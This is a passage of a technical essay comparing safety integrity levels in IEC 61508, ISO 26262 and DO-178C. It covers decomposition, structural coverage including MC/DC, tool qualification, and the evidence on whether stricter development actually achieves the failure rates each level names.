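| Major | Significantly lower safety margin or higher crew workload | C | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margin or higher crew workload | D | 10⁻³ |
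| No effect | None on safety or crew workload | E | None |

In some aircraft, a computer moves the elevator, the surface that raises or lowers the nose. If a wrong command near the ground could crash the aircraft, the failure condition is catastrophic and the software that calculates the command starts at level A. The same computer may also keep a log for mechanics. If losing the log would not affect safety, the logging program could be level E, but only if developers separate the two programs so that an error in one cannot disturb the other. Otherwise, the logging program could contribute to the catastrophic condition and would also need level A.

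The probability limits apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems. Engineers show that a wrong elevator command is rare enough by combining the failure rates of sensors, computers and power supplies, without adding a failure rate for the software. Van Eikema Hommes reports that DO-178C rules out software reliability metrics in safety assessments.

### Why the levels do not convert

The three schemes use severity and likelihood differently, as the table shows.

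| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C with ARP4754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the level | A safety function | A safety goal, and the requirements derived from it | An aircraft function, and the items that carry it out |
| Role of severity | Helps set the tolerable rate of the event | One of three classes | Sets the basic level |
| Role of likelihood | Rate of the event without the function | Frequency of the driving situation, and the driver's chance of avoiding harm | None in the basic level |
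| Lowest to highest | SIL 1 to 4 | QM, then ASIL A to D | E to A |

A function that prevents a disaster may need no SIL if the disaster is rare enough. Suppose that an explosion at a plant would kill many people but would happen only once in 10,000 years without protection, and that the owner again tolerates one in 50,000 years. The protective function has to prevent only four explosions out of five. That is a fivefold reduction, and SIL 1 begins at tenfold. A rule that considered only severity would give the same function the highest level.

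The standards also differ in who decides what risk is tolerable. Under IEC 61508, assessors must state a tolerable rate or use a method with one built in, and anyone who disagrees can challenge that rate. ISO 26262 aims at the absence of "unreasonable risk", a term that Van Eikema Hommes finds insufficiently defined. In practice, the committee that wrote the lookup table decided which combinations of injury, exposure and control deserve special effort. A car maker can question the classes an assessor chose but has little room to dispute the table itself.

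ISO 26262 contains no official conversion from ASILs to SILs. Commercial publications often pair ASIL D with SIL 3, but they differ on whether it corresponds to aviation's level A, level B or something between the two. The letters are easy to confuse because D is the strictest ASIL, while A is the strictest level in aviation. The worst outcomes also differ greatly in scale, since a road vehicle failure can kill everyone in a full van and people in other vehicles, whereas an airliner failure can kill hundreds.

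The term "SIL" has not always had one meaning. Def Stan 00-56, the British defence standard in Redmill's comparison, based the SIL of the first function protecting against a hazard on severity. If a second function protected against the same hazard, its SIL also depended on how likely the first was to fail. Redmill concluded that anyone who mentions a SIL should say which standard it comes from.

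### How architecture lowers a component's level

A hazard's level need not apply in full to every component. If harm requires two independent components to fail together, a developer may be able to build each to a lower level. ISO 26262 calls this decomposition and permits these pairs:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A; B and B; D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A; C and QM |
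| ASIL B | A and A; B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

The levels in each pair add up to the original level if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Developers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) means a component built to ASIL B as part of a function that needs ASIL D. For example, a car has at least two headlights, so developers can build each to ASIL A and still meet ASIL B for the lighting as a whole, provided that no shared part can put out both.

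In aviation, a function has one level, and the items that carry it out, such as a computer or its software, have their own. If a catastrophic failure condition requires two independent functions to fail, ARP4754 lets developers build one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. For a hazardous condition, the choices are B with at least D, or C for both. According to a comparison of industries presented at ETR2017 (2017), the aviation guidance takes architecture into account only once, at the system level, whereas the automotive guidance does so at any level of the design.

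Sometimes the other component already exists. Schrade analyzed brakes that electric motors apply at each wheel and found that a car with no other brakes needs ASIL D for low decelerations. The first such brakes planned for mass production would work only on the rear wheels, with ordinary hydraulic brakes at the front, which greatly reduces the safety requirements for the electric brakes.

Def Stan 00-56 sometimes required a second function because it limited how low a failure probability developers could claim for a single function, even one at SIL 4. Redmill gives the example of a catastrophic accident that is "probable" and must become "improbable", on a scale where "remote" lies between them. One SIL 4 function could not justify a claim better than "remote", so the developer had to add another.

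Redmill had also heard an engineer say of IEC 61508 that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". He called the statement dangerous because, of the standards he had compared, only Def Stan 00-56 allowed such combinations, and only under strict rules about independence. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has since introduced a limited version of this. If two sufficiently independent elements are each good enough for one level with respect to systematic failures, developers may treat the pair as good enough for the next level up.

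Allowing an increase of only one level when two functions are combined is cautious. Two shutdown functions that each failed on one demand in 200 would both be in the SIL 2 band. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on one demand in 40,000, which is in the SIL 4 band. But two programs written from the same wrong specification can fail on the same input, and two copies of one program certainly will if its output depends only on that input.

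A failure in the part that combines the two components' outputs can defeat both components. Def Stan 00-56 therefore accepted two independent SIL 3 components as a SIL 4 function only if that part was itself SIL 4.

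## What a higher level requires of developers

A higher level requires more activities, stricter versions of those required at lower levels, more separation between the people who build the software and the people who check it, and more complete records. Each requirement serves to prevent or reveal a particular kind of fault. A developer who wants to replace a requirement, or meet it in a new way, needs to know which kind of fault it addresses.

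### The objectives of DO-178C

DO-178C sets objectives, which are results that developers must show, such as that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. DO-178C also describes activities that would meet the objectives, but developers may propose others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules, but not the only way (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). Developers who choose it should meet every objective for their software's level.

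| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | High-level requirements, tests against them, control of versions |
| C | 62 | 5 | Low-level requirements, checks of design and source code, statement coverage |
| B | 69 | 18 | Decision coverage, a design that suits the target computer, 13 more independent checks |
| A | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision coverage, checks of untraceable machine code, 12 more independent checks |

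Level E has no objectives. "Independence" means that the person who checks a piece of work is not its author.

Most of the objectives first apply at level C. At level D, developers write high-level requirements and test the finished program against them, but no objective concerns the source code. The FAA does not count the source code among the records that define the approved design of a level D product. From level C upward, developers must also check the design and the code. Levels B and A together add only nine objectives, but the number that need independence rises from 5 to 30, so the main change at these levels is who does the checking.

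In *Explicate '78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C level by level. In their account, half of the objectives at level D concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the certification authority. Configuration management means tracking every version of every document and program. The table lists the faults that these activities and several others address. The rows on versions and problem reports are based on Holloway and Graydon, and the others are inferred from what each activity can detect.

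| Demand | Fault it serves to prevent or reveal |
|---|---|
| Review of requirements for accuracy and consistency | Programmers build to a requirement that is wrong, ambiguous or in conflict with another |
| Traceability | A requirement has no code, or a piece of code has no requirement |
| Robustness tests | The program behaves dangerously when an input is abnormal |
| Tests on the target computer | The program works on the developer's machine but not on the one in the aircraft |
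| Independence | An author who misread a requirement misreads it again when checking the code |
| Labeled versions and baselines | The test results belong to a different version from the one in service |
| Problem reports | Someone finds a fault, but nobody deals with it |
| Control of compilers and other tools | Developers rebuild the program and get different machine code |
| Control of loading | A mechanic installs an unauthorized version |
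| Quality assurance | The team skips work that its plan promised |

Configuration management includes labeling versions, so if the bank changed its refund tool after testing it, the labels would show that the test results no longer applied. Configuration management is required from level D upward, but at higher levels, more of the documents fall under its stricter controls.

All of this work starts from the requirements for the wider system. Holloway and Graydon point out that if those requirements are wrong, developers who follow DO-178C may implement them correctly anyway. A separate safety process has to find the mistake. Holloway and Graydon also found no objective that directly requires developers to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. This is a serious gap to leave to another process, given the Health and Safety Executive's findings on wrong specifications.

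### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes how DO-178B requires stricter coverage at higher levels, and DO-178C keeps the same steps. Level D requires no structural coverage. Level C requires the tests to run every statement at least once (statement coverage). Level B also requires them to make every decision come out both true and false (decision coverage). Level A also requires them to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own (modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC).

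Suppose the bank's refund tool pays a refund if the amount is within the limit and the customer has confirmed the request, either in the bank's app or by phone. The code combines three conditions into one decision, and four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Within limit | Confirmed in app | Confirmed by phone | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Pay |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
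| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Pay |

If the code has no separate instructions for a refusal, test 1 alone achieves statement coverage. But a faulty program that paid every refund would pass test 1. Adding test 2, in which the amount is too high and the tool must refuse, achieves decision coverage and exposes that fault. Yet a program that checked only the amount would pass both tests and still pay a thief who had confirmed nothing.

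Test 3 exposes this second fault. It differs from test 1 only in the app confirmation, so the two tests together show that this condition affects the result. Tests 1 and 2 show the same for the limit, and tests 3 and 4 for the phone confirmation. A program that ignored the phone confirmation would fail test 4.

In general, a decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For three conditions, that is a minimum of four tests instead of eight. The difference grows quickly, and Hayhurst and colleagues report that a few logical expressions in level A software from five airborne systems had 36 or more conditions. Testing all 69 billion or so combinations of 36 independent inputs would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. However, about four fifths of the roughly 20,000 expressions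 had only one condition, and for those MC/DC requires no more tests than decision coverage.

Tests can achieve complete MC/DC even when the code is wrong. If the programmer had mistakenly written the rule to accept exactly one kind of confirmation, all four tests would pass, and each condition would still change the outcome on its own. But the tool would refuse every customer who had confirmed both in the app and by phone. Hayhurst and colleagues describe the same weakness for a decision with two inputs, which testers can remove by adding the case in which both are true. A tester who worked from the requirement would probably have included that case.

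Under DO-178C, testers should write their tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Suppose a programmer made trials easier by having a refund tool pay without confirmation when the account number is 99999, then forgot to remove this shortcut. No requirement mentions it, so the tests are unlikely to use it. Every test may pass, but the coverage report will show lines that never ran. The developers then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

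Developers measure coverage mainly because tests based on requirements can show that the intended functions work but not that the program does nothing else, according to a clarification of DO-178B that Hayhurst and colleagues quote. Reading the unexecuted lines and writing tests to run them would raise the coverage figure but defeat this purpose, because a tester who takes the expected result from the code will tend to accept whatever the code does. Such tests also cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

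Tests that cover all the source code may not cover all the machine code that the computer runs, because a compiler can turn one statement into several instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every source statement may reach 75 percent or less of the machine code. At level A, developers must therefore also verify any machine code that they cannot trace back to the source. This check is meant to catch faults that the compiler introduced, which a review of the source code would not reveal.

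### Tables of techniques

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 rely more on lists of methods. The tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, rate each technique at each SIL. *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, by Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward, reproduces the 1998 edition's recommendations for checking code. Three of the five rows are below, with the faults each technique can reveal. "HR" means highly recommended, "R" means recommended, and a dash means the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique.

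| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR | Mistakes visible in the code without running it, such as reading a variable that has no value yet |
| Probabilistic testing | – | R | R | HR | Faults that cause failures too often in expected use |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR | Departures from the specification, including on inputs that nobody tested |

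Part 6 of ISO 26262 has similar tables, which list 75 software techniques in the edition examined by *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017). These rows come from the Part 6 table on handling errors. Two plus signs mean highly recommended, one means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
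| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + | Repair data that has become corrupted |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ | Keep the essential functions working when another part fails |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ | Prevent one faulty component from deciding the result alone |

Developers use static analysis and proof to look for faults before the product enters service. The techniques in the ISO table limit the effects of the faults that remain. A higher ASIL can therefore change the design of the car's software as well as the way developers check it.

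Hennell and colleagues object to grading techniques by level. Each technique finds particular classes of fault, so developers who drop one at a lower level lose the ability to find those faults. Neither IEC 61508 nor DO-178B explains why the faults matter less at lower levels. In the refund example, a team that stopped at decision coverage could miss a check that ignores confirmation altogether, and assigning the tool a lower level does not make that fault less harmful.

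Under one proposal, developers would look for every type of fault in all critical software, and would look more times at higher levels. At SIL 2, they would apply one set of techniques that could in principle find all the faults. They would apply two independent sets at SIL 3 and three at SIL 4. The three candidate sets are static analysis with formal methods, testing to high structural coverage, and statistical testing on inputs typical of real use. If software that passed any one set had a failure probability of 10⁻², software that passed three fully independent sets would have a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

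That multiplication is the weakest part of the proposal. Hennell and colleagues admit that the individual probabilities would be very hard to estimate and that nobody knows how independent the sets are. Nor can anyone prove that a set finds every fault. But their objection to existing schemes does not depend on the multiplication. These schemes save money at lower levels by not looking for some kinds of fault. That may be sensible when a failure would do little harm, but it means developers cannot assume that a lower level provides the same protection to a lesser degree.

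### Systematic capability

A SIL belongs to a function, so IEC 61508 grades a component by its systematic capability (SC), which is its suitability, with respect to systematic failures, for a function with a given SIL. Ladkin explained the idea in a 2020 exchange with Olwen, a fellow contributor to a system safety mailing list. A component with SC 3 is good enough for a SIL 3 function, but one with SC 2 is not, at least on its own.

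The number is a grade that is not based on a failure rate. Developers broadly earn a higher grade by using more of the listed techniques. Ladkin thinks the general idea is sound. He would rely more on software whose developers had used SPARK (a programming language designed for proving properties of code) thoroughly and then used checked compilers than on code from an unsupervised contractor.

However, Olwen is wary of how the standard awards the grade. An assessor can record that the developers used formal methods without asking what they proved or why. A proof that a refund total never overflows would count the same as a proof that no refund is issued without confirmation, though only the second addresses theft. Olwen reports often seeing firms tick boxes without considering whether a practice suited its purpose. That is one person's experience, but it shows why the name of a technique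 is poor evidence unless the record also states which fault the developers used it to find.

### Tools whose output nobody checks

Developers leave much of this work to software tools. A faulty tool can introduce an error into the product or hide an existing one. DO-178C therefore requires tool qualification when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification must provide at least as much confidence as the process would have. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the requirements for five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

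| What the tool could do | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | A generator that writes code from diagrams | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to drop or reduce other work | An analyzer that rules out overflow, so that developers omit other protection against it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
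| Miss an error, without that further reliance | A tool that measures structural coverage | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Rapita Systems, which makes testing tools, lists the levels in the first two rows. A tool in the third row can still do harm. If the coverage tool wrongly reported that the tests had run the refund shortcut, the developers would have no reason to investigate the shortcut. But a faulty code generator could create the shortcut, which the coverage tool could not, so the generator needs much stricter treatment.

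At TQL-5, the assessor can judge the tool without examining its internals. As Holloway and Graydon describe it, the developers state what they need the tool to do, install it correctly in their own environment and verify that its output meets that need. They also track its versions and examine its known problems. TQL-4 adds more detailed requirements for the tool and evidence that its code satisfies them. A supplier that didn't build its tool to such requirements may be unable or unwilling to provide that evidence.

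Developers can avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output themselves. If they review and test generated code as thoroughly as handwritten code, they should catch the generator's errors as they would a programmer's. They then lose most of the benefit, because the tool was meant to avoid that work. Qualification also applies to a stated use, so a team that starts relying on a tool for something new has to reconsider its qualification. AdaCore, another tool supplier, notes that DO-330 is not specific to aviation, so other industries can adopt it and set their own rules for choosing among the five levels.

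### Replacing one demand with another

The rule for tools lets developers remove a process if its replacement gives at least as much confidence. To apply the same test to any other demand, they need to know what that demand contributes, and the standards seldom explain this. When Holloway and Graydon tried to write down why each group of objectives was sufficient, they often found no reason in DO-178C or its supporting documents. The committee that wrote DO-178C had generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but its members agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on why an objective belonged at one level and not another.

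An assessor faced with an unusual method therefore has to work out the purpose before judging the substitute, and two assessors may reach different answers. Holloway and Graydon suspect this contributes to the differences developers notice between assessors.

Researchers at the University of York and the defence company QinetiQ worked on one such substitution, formal proof in place of testing. They argued that evidence from a proof could be at least as convincing as evidence from the tests it replaced, and submitted their results to the group that wrote the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. A proof about the refund tool's source code could cover every combination of limit and confirmation, more than the four MC/DC tests cover. It would not reveal a compiler error or a mismatch with the bank's server, so the developers would still have to run the program on that server.

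## Whether more rigor produces the reliability a level names

Suppose an assessor approves a plant's shutdown function because its developers followed the rules for SIL 3. The assessor may believe only that stricter development leaves fewer dangerous faults, so the software is probably safer than it would have been at SIL 1. Believing that SIL 3 development yields software that meets the SIL 3 failure rate requires different evidence. If each step up the scale halved the number of dangerous faults, stricter development might be well worth its cost, but it would fall far short of the tenfold improvement in failure rate that separates one SIL from the next.

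In the teaching slide *Safety Integrity Levels*, Johnson calls the reasoning behind the levels circular, because confirming that the process works requires the measurement it replaces.

### Whether stricter work leaves fewer faults

Defect counts suggest that rigor helps. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that he and three other specialists agreed in 2004 that good practice left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code. Praxis High Integrity Systems, a British firm known for mathematical methods of specification and proof, recorded 0.22 defects per 1,000 lines on a shipboard system that advises on helicopter landings, and 0.04 on a smart card project two years later. Those rates amount to about six defects in the first system's 27,000 lines and four in the second's 100,000.

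Nobody compared these systems with less strictly built versions of them, so the firm's staff may deserve as much credit as its methods. Ladkin also separates mathematical methods, which demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error, from following a model of the development process. A proof that a calculation cannot overflow, for example, removes one type of fault. Ladkin wrote in 2005 that nobody had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development model and product quality. An approved development plan removes faults only if it changes what people do. The integrity-level standards require both kinds of work.

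The failures that occur in service also suggest that rigor reduces some kinds of fault. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011), which examines DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. *A small taste of what we're up against*, a post to a system safety mailing list, describes one such failure, in which logic meant to keep an aircraft's spoilers and reverse thrust from deploying in flight also delayed them for nine seconds after a landing in a strong crosswind. In software that is not safety-related, the post attributes a much higher proportion of incidents to coding errors, such as the stray line that stopped Apple's software from checking whether a website's certificate was valid. One would expect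 this pattern if DO-178B worked, since it mostly checks code against requirements and leaves the requirements to another process.

There is much less evidence that one level is better than the level below it. Andy German reported that static analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B software. *Thorough Test Suite?*, a post by a team leader at Lloyd's Register, appears to concern the same exercise, in which two firms analyzed the level A and B code of one aircraft. According to the team leader, most of that code had not been through the full DO-178B verification process. In the worst program, which had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines, the design did not match the requirements and the code did not match the design. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what full compliance at level A adds. The difference might be small anyway, because level A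 adds only two objectives and a dozen independent checks to what level B requires.

The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) offers a possible reason for small differences. It reports that developers of dependable systems carried out far more reviews, documentation and testing than commercial developers, but used the same underlying methods. Repeating a review will not reveal a fault that reviews of that kind cannot detect. McDermid, in *Software Safety*, also questioned how far anyone could find evidence that risk varies with level. The safest conclusion is that some strict techniques remove the faults they target. It is still unclear whether the full set of activities required at one level consistently produces more reliable software than the set required at the level below.

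### From remaining faults to a failure rate

The failure rates attached to levels come from calculations about harm. Rushby gives one derivation of aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must occur less often than about once in 10⁹ hours. This calculation does not depend on what software developers can achieve.

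Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, made the corresponding objection to IEC 61508. He found no technical basis for linking the standard's recommended techniques to the failure rate each SIL implies. Like Littlewood, he thought one could at best show a link on average.

A count of remaining faults does not give a failure rate directly, because one fault may cause a failure every day and another once in a century. Bishop and his colleague Bloomfield had developed a theory that sets an upper limit. Suppose a program contains N faults, testers run it for T hours on an unchanging mix of inputs, and developers fix each fault once it has caused d failures. The failure rate λ afterwards satisfies

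λ ≤ Nd ÷ (eT)

where e is about 2.718. During development, d is normally 1.

The limit is easiest to understand for a single fault that developers fix after its first failure. If the fault causes failures at an average rate of r per hour, the probability that it stays hidden throughout a test of T hours is e^(−rT). Its average contribution to the later failure rate is therefore r × e^(−rT). This contribution is small when r is large, because the fault will probably appear during the test, and when r is small, because the fault rarely causes failures. It is largest at r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), so N faults can contribute at most N/(eT).

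Rearranging the formula gives the number of dangerous faults allowed at each SIL. The table assumes 10,000 hours of testing, which is more than a year.

| SIL | Highest allowed rate of dangerous failures per hour | Highest expected number of dangerous faults | Lowest chance of having no dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
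| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

An expected 0.27 faults per program means that roughly 27 programs in 100 contain a dangerous fault. Each step up the scale requires developers to reduce the expected number of dangerous faults by a factor of ten. Bishop thinks this partly justifies the extra rigor at higher levels, but notes that it is hard to determine how much the extra techniques reduce that number.

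He then applied the formula to a real project whose developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1. The program had 200,000 lines of new code. Checking and testing revealed 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in discoveries, Bishop and his colleagues estimated that 20 to 40 faults remained at the start of operational testing, including one or two dangerous ones. The final test lasted 1,060 hours. The formula gives an average of at least 2,880 hours between dangerous failures if one dangerous fault was left, and at least 1,440 hours if two were, while the SIL 1 band starts at 100,000 hours.

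The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That is consistent with both Bishop's prediction and SIL 1, which would take 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate at 95 percent confidence. The evidence against SIL 1 therefore rests on the estimate of remaining faults. Seven less serious faults appeared during the run, or one about every 430 hours. The formula had given a minimum of 72 to 144 hours, so it was pessimistic by a factor of three to six, as a worst-case limit should be. Bishop cites empirical arguments that the true rate is at best about ten times lower than the limit. Even ten times 2,880 hours would leave this program well short of the SIL 1 band.

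The system was still safe enough for its purpose because other protections around it dealt with most of the consequences of a dangerous failure. The data come from only one project, though Bishop says they are fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

Bishop's strongest argument is that the number of faults tends to grow in proportion to the length of the program. A process that leaves three faults in 1,000 lines would leave 3,000 in a million. If the SIL 1 team had used the same process on only 10,000 lines, Bishop would expect about 0.05 dangerous faults after release, which is within the limit in the table. That limit assumes 10,000 hours of testing. With the project's actual 1,060 hours, the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, just outside the SIL 1 band. The same techniques can therefore produce software inside or outside the band, depending on how much code there is and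 how long it has run. IEC 61508 organizes its tables of techniques by SIL and does not adjust them for program size.

### Operating records on railways and aircraft

Railways use thousands of pieces of signaling equipment that their makers claim meet SIL 4, so that level can be checked against experience. The railway standards themselves make the link between rigor and failure rate look doubtful, because EN 50128, which covers software, prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although their target failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

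Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, estimated that such equipment had accumulated about 7.1 × 10⁸ hours in service. He counted four types of interlocking (the trackside system that prevents signals from sending trains into conflict) and the onboard units of the European Rail Traffic Management System. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment but cautiously assumed one, which gives an accident rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

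A SIL limits dangerous failures, however, and most dangerous failures on a railway do not cause an accident. The conflicting track may be empty, or a driver may notice the danger in time. Railways publish very little about unsafe failures of electronic signaling, so Short used the ratio of events to accidents for trains passing red signals. Between 1992 and 2001, British trains passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year, and four accidents resulted, or one in about 500 events. Short allowed for a range of 100 to 1,000 events per accident and inferred between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band. His count includes both random and systematic failures, since operators cannot predict either.

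Several steps in this estimate are weak:

- Short took most of his equipment numbers from manufacturers' publications and assumed steady growth in installations. For one interlocking, he had to guess the number in service from the number of signals it controlled.
- Assuming one accident when there were none gives an upper limit at only about 63 percent confidence. The 3/n bound at 95 percent raises the accident rate to 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
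- A driver who passes a red signal may realize the mistake and brake, but one who sees a false green has no reason to. If false greens therefore cause accidents more often, Short has inferred too many unsafe failures.
- Some of the interlockings are older than the standards. Short argues that their designers already followed the practices that the standards later codified, which is plausible but makes it impossible to credit the standards with the result.

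Short also doubled the interlockings' operating hours and added equipment for which he had no data. He assumed that 25 trackside control units and 25 axle counters, which detect trains, had been running for every interlocking. The estimate then fell to 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. He calls this a conjecture. More than 98 percent of the hours in it are assumed, and an average dominated by axle counters and trackside units would be weak evidence about interlockings. His data also include no equipment built to lower levels, so they cannot show whether SIL 4 development made the equipment more reliable.

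Comparable studies are rare. Short cites one by Shooman (1996), who analyzed FAA databases and found evidence suggesting fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for avionics software that could contribute to a catastrophe. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is a hundred times lower. The railway and aviation results both indicate that careful industries build very reliable software, but they do not confirm the failure rates associated with the top levels.

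### Why DO-178B seems to work

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, largely as its designers had specified. The crashes fit Rushby's observation about requirements, but they make his 2011 statement out of date.

He was trying to resolve a conundrum. Aviation's limits are rates of failure, whereas the objectives of DO-178B concern correctness, with more of them at higher levels. It isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should imply a lower failure rate. Rushby's answer uses the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software must also have the right requirements, so perfection is more than agreement with the specification.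 For a single demand,

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

because perfect software contributes nothing. Assessors of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect and test it until they can put the second factor below 10⁻³. If they accepted that good development gives at least a 90 percent chance of perfection, they would need to test only to 10⁻² for the same overall result. Aircraft certification does the reverse. It assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the development process has to account for the whole 10⁻⁹.

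Rushby doubts that it does. He points to incidents involving software that had flown far fewer than 10⁹ hours, and suggests that the actual failure rate may be about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft makers also test complete systems heavily, without claiming credit for those tests under DO-178B, which might plausibly put the second factor below 10⁻³. Level A development would then need to deliver only a 10⁻⁴ chance of imperfection to explain the record. Rushby admits that this calculation is loose, particularly in treating hourly rates like probabilities per demand. Still, it shows that one good record can support very different estimates of what the standard contributes.

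Some of the credit may belong to factors other than the standard and the tests. Rushby mentioned thorough accident investigation, a few suppliers with long experience, close supervision by aircraft manufacturers, and designs that change substantially only every 10 or 20 years. He worried that the industry was outsourcing software to companies without that experience. He also reported that flight software doubles in size every two years, so the number of failures will grow too if the density of faults stays constant.

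In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway point out that careful developers may both comply with standards and build safe systems, in which case compliance and safety would occur together even if the standard contributed little. Some participants in a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organized thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard.

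A standard could still be useful without guaranteeing a failure rate. Graydon and Holloway list several things people might mean when they say a standard works. It might make developers more likely to catch specific known mistakes, teach good practice, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. None of these benefits would justify using a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ in a risk calculation.

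### A target is not a result

Redmill defends levels by distinguishing their use from their misuse. In his view, a SIL is a target for a safety function and a guide to choosing development processes. People misuse it when they treat the target as an achievement. He quotes Hamilton and Rees, who warn against concluding that a system is SIL 3 because the customer required SIL 3 and the developers followed the SIL 3 process. The process produces the kind of evidence that good practice expects at SIL 3, and an assessor can confirm that the developers followed it. Redmill adds that such evidence raises confidence but usually cannot show that the function meets its target.

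Some suppliers make the reverse mistake and call a system "SIL 2" because they have estimated a suitable failure rate, even though nobody followed the processes for SIL 2. Redmill wants suppliers to state instead how they developed and tested a component, who assessed it independently and where it has been in service. He calls this a miniature safety case. Customers would still have to assess each new application.

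A level also leaves out properties that may matter more than reliability. In one of Redmill's cases, an air traffic control system crashed after a brief power loss and took about an hour to restart. Radar and backup systems were down throughout, and controllers had only an outdated radio link to pilots. A SIL concerns how often a function fails and does not indicate how quickly the system recovers.

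Redmill's distinction is sound, but it weakens the case for levels more than he acknowledges. The owner of the chemical reactor calculated that the shutdown function must fail no more than once in 2,500 demands, and therefore specified SIL 3. The plant is tolerably safe only if the function performs that well. If SIL 3 is only a target, the owner still needs some other reason to believe the risk has fallen far enough. Redmill cites Lindsay and McDermid's complaint that existing approaches offer little guidance on checking this.

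### Assurance cases

An assurance case makes that missing reason explicit. Developers state a claim about the system, cite their evidence, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. For the bank's refund tool, the claim might be that it never pays without the customer's confirmation. The evidence could include a proof about the source code and tests on the bank's server, and the argument would explain how the tests cover errors that the proof cannot. McDermid saw potential advantages in evidence about the product itself. *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper on organizing such evidence, treats the justification for a particular combination of techniques as an important part of the case.

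Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the assurance case that DO-178C leaves unstated. Their top claim for level D is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This claim is supported by two others, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements given to the software and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. A separate argument addresses confidence in the evidence, including matters such as planning and version control. The step from correctness to safety depends on the separate process that sets the system requirements, which some critics of the standard overlook because the standard's text obscures it.

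Holloway and Graydon also ask why, if three properties of the high-level requirements are enough at level D, level C demands more. They conclude that the answer depends on the details of an actual project, including how much confidence the project needs.

Rushby would keep the standards and add the argument to them. He shows the value of doing so with MC/DC, the coverage measure for level A. MC/DC makes testing more thorough and reveals unexplained code. It also forces developers to write requirements almost as detailed as the code's branches, because testers must derive the tests from those requirements. A developer who replaced MC/DC with another thorough form of testing might lose this last benefit without noticing.

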